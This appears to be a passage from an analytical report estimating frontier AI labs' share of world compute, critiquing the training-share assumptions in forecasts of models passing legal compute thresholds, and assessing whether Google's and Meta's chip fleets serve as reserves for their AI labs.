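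The labs' share also rose during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year, which implies about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024. The five labs' compute was then about 1.5 million H100e, or 22% of the compute sold, and their share was 31% a year later. Epoch's 2024 figures for DeepMind and Meta's lab are largely guesses, but the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, for which the evidence is better, rose similarly, from 12% to 18%.

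In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's stock triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. Reading the world total as frontier compute would then be a much smaller mistake than it is today. But anyone using the growth of the world's stock to estimate the two labs' growth would underestimate it by a factor of 1.8 after two years.

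### Training shares in forecasts

Some forecasts estimate the compute that companies will use for training as an assumed share of a larger total. Kumar and Manning do this to predict how many models will exceed the thresholds in law. They project total AI compute and assign 40% of it to training runs for released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast is that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306.

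Dean's 40% estimate covers only the share of OpenAI's own compute that went to training runs in 2024. OpenAI had no ads to rank and no chips to rent out that year, so its split can't describe a company that does either, let alone the world as a whole.

Dean also calls this part of his work "a best guess not an informed forecast". As a check, he suggests that OpenAI could have used 100,000 H100s for four months of pre-training and the same number for two and a half months of reinforcement learning. Together, the two would have used about 22% of an average of 250,000 H100s over the year, a little over half of the 40% share they are meant to support.

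His figures imply a much smaller training share for the world as a whole. He estimated that at the end of 2024 OpenAI used 5% of the world's compute, Anthropic 4%, xAI 2%, Google's frontier work 6%, Meta's 4% and China's 3%, or 24% in all. If each spent 40% of its compute on training runs, those runs would take about 10% of the world's compute. Smaller developers and ad teams also train models, but not frontier ones.

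Kumar and Manning take a growth rate from Dean's forecast in the same way. They give three-quarters of the weight to growth by a factor of 3.4 a year, which they treat as the growth of all AI compute. In the forecast, 3.4 is the growth of the leading company's compute. The world's stock grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, and the leading company's share of it grows by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which is closer to 3.4 than to 2.25, so this error may have done little harm so far.

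The 90% in Kumar and Manning's alternative scenario comes from *GATE* (2025), an economic simulation of AI automation that splits compute between training and inference. The simulated training share is 90% in 2024 and 2025, and 70% after that. These shares are outputs of the simulation, not measurements of what companies do. Kumar and Manning suggest that *GATE* may count research experiments as training, but this can't explain the whole gap, because training runs, synthetic data, experiments and AI-assisted research total only 65% in Dean's breakdown of OpenAI's compute.

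The table compares the median number of models above 10²⁵ operations under the two sets of shares.

| End of year | Training share based on Dean | Models | Training share from *GATE* | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40% | 23 | 90% | 46 |
| 2025 | 40% | 45 | 90% | 74 |
| 2026 | 40% | 77 | 70% | 114 |
| 2027 | 30% | 117 | 70% | 160 |
| 2028 | 30% | 165 | 70% | 221 |

Epoch AI had counted 24 such models at the end of 2024, which makes the 40% share look like the better choice. But the count tests only the product of total compute and the training share, so a 90% share with less than half as much total compute would match it equally well. Kumar and Manning also set the largest model of 2024 at the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which partly explains why their model count came out right.

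Fixing the largest model's size also explains why the 90% share doubles the count for 2024, while the 70% share raises the 2028 count by only a third. In 2024 the extra compute can't make the largest model bigger, so it produces more models. In later years the largest run grows with the total, so the extra compute mostly makes every model larger, which lifts only some of them over the threshold. A forecast of the largest run's size would be much more sensitive to the share, since 70% instead of 30% would make that run more than twice as large.

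Applying these shares to all the world's chips would greatly overstate frontier compute. Forty percent of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 is 6.4 million, more than the five labs had for development and serving combined, and 90% is 14.4 million. Kumar and Manning avoid errors on this scale because they calculate their totals from the training compute of known models, not from a count of chips.

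### The fleet as a reserve

However, managers can move chips between teams, so the chips a company owns could be a better guide to its lab's future compute than the chips the lab uses today. Dean used this reasoning in his forecast. He thought Google and Meta were using about 30% of their fleets for frontier development in 2024, and expected the share to reach 90% at Google and 80% at Meta by the end of 2027.

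He projects that Google will own about 18 million H100e by then and use 16 million of them for frontier development. If he is right, assuming that the lab would get the whole fleet would overestimate its compute by only about 10%, while applying the 2024 share would give 5.4 million, a third of the actual figure.

Such a shift is easier when the fleet is growing, because managers can give new chips to the lab without taking any from other teams. Meta's running fleet roughly tripled in 2025, to 1.72 million H100e, of which about 830,000 were outside MSL. If the fleet triples again and the number outside MSL stays the same, MSL's share rises from 52% to 84%. If the number outside MSL doubles instead, which is plausible given how much larger Meta wants to make its ad models, MSL's share rises to 68%.

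Meta has done this before. The GPUs it had ordered beyond what Reels needed helped it train Llama, and in 2025 Mark Zuckerberg put Meta Superintelligence Labs ahead of the ads business. Google, which starts its planning with what frontier research needs, could presumably make a similar choice.

Google has less room to shift chips to frontier models because it has promised a large part of its fleet to customers. By Epoch AI's middle estimates, Google was running 3.42 million H100e at the end of 2025. DeepMind had 1.58 million, Cloud's other uses took about 1.1 million, and Google's other products took about 740,000. If Google gave DeepMind all the chips used for those other products, including ads, video recommendations and Waymo, DeepMind would have 2.3 million. That is more than OpenAI had, but only 68% of Google's fleet.

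To go further, Google would have to take chips from Cloud. If Cloud keeps half of the compute, DeepMind can reach Dean's 90% only if Gemini takes at least 80% of Cloud's half. Epoch AI's guess for that share in 2025 was 35%. Cloud's backlog of orders makes reaching 80% very unlikely by the end of 2027, and Google has started to sell some TPUs outright.

Whether a company's own lab can count on chips rented to others depends on the contract. Microsoft has sold some GPUs to customers for their entire useful life, so its own lab can't count on them. SpaceX can cancel its contract with Google at 90 days' notice, so the chips Google rents are still nearly a reserve for SpaceXAI.

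Meta has no comparable obligations, but its ads business would lose revenue if it lost chips. Half of the 830,000 H100e outside MSL would cost about $4.7 billion a year to rent at $1.30 an hour each, or 2.4% of Meta's 2025 ad revenue. If losing those chips cut ad revenue by more than that, Meta would do better to leave them in place and rent the same amount for MSL. Meta credits single improvements to its ranking systems with raising conversions by 3 to 5%, so it seems quite possible that halving the compute would cut ad revenue by more than 2.4%.

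This calculation treats all the chips outside MSL as ranking chips, and the last chips added to ranking probably earn much less than the first. Taking a tenth of the ranking chips might cost almost nothing. The case for leaving them in place also depends on Meta being able to rent compute, which became harder during 2026. Meta can therefore take a few chips from ranking at low cost, or many in an emergency.

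The reserve would probably add more to a lab's total compute than to its largest training run. Chips that serve ads may be spread over many sites, without the connections that a very large run needs. Meta could still use them to run experiments, generate synthetic data or serve Muse, which would free part of a large cluster for training.

Compute growth in 2025 is a small test of the argument. If fleet size predicted frontier capacity better than current use did, the labs inside Google and Meta should have gained on OpenAI, since their parents owned 3.5 and 2.2 times as much compute as OpenAI used at the end of 2024. By Epoch AI's middle estimates, DeepMind's compute grew 3.8-fold during the year and that of Meta's lab fourfold, while OpenAI's grew 4.5-fold and Anthropic's 5.7-fold. Meta's lab fell from 65% of OpenAI's compute at the start of the year to 57% at the end.

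One year is a short time in which to judge the value of a compute reserve, and DeepMind's growth is weak evidence because its 2024 share is a guess. The evidence about Meta is better because Zuckerberg did redirect compute to the lab that year, but the lab seems only to have kept up.

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips, but they can rent them from other companies' fleets. OpenAI expects its capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year. If an estimate of DeepMind's capacity includes chips that Google might one day give it, estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic should include the chips they might one day rent, some of which Google owns.
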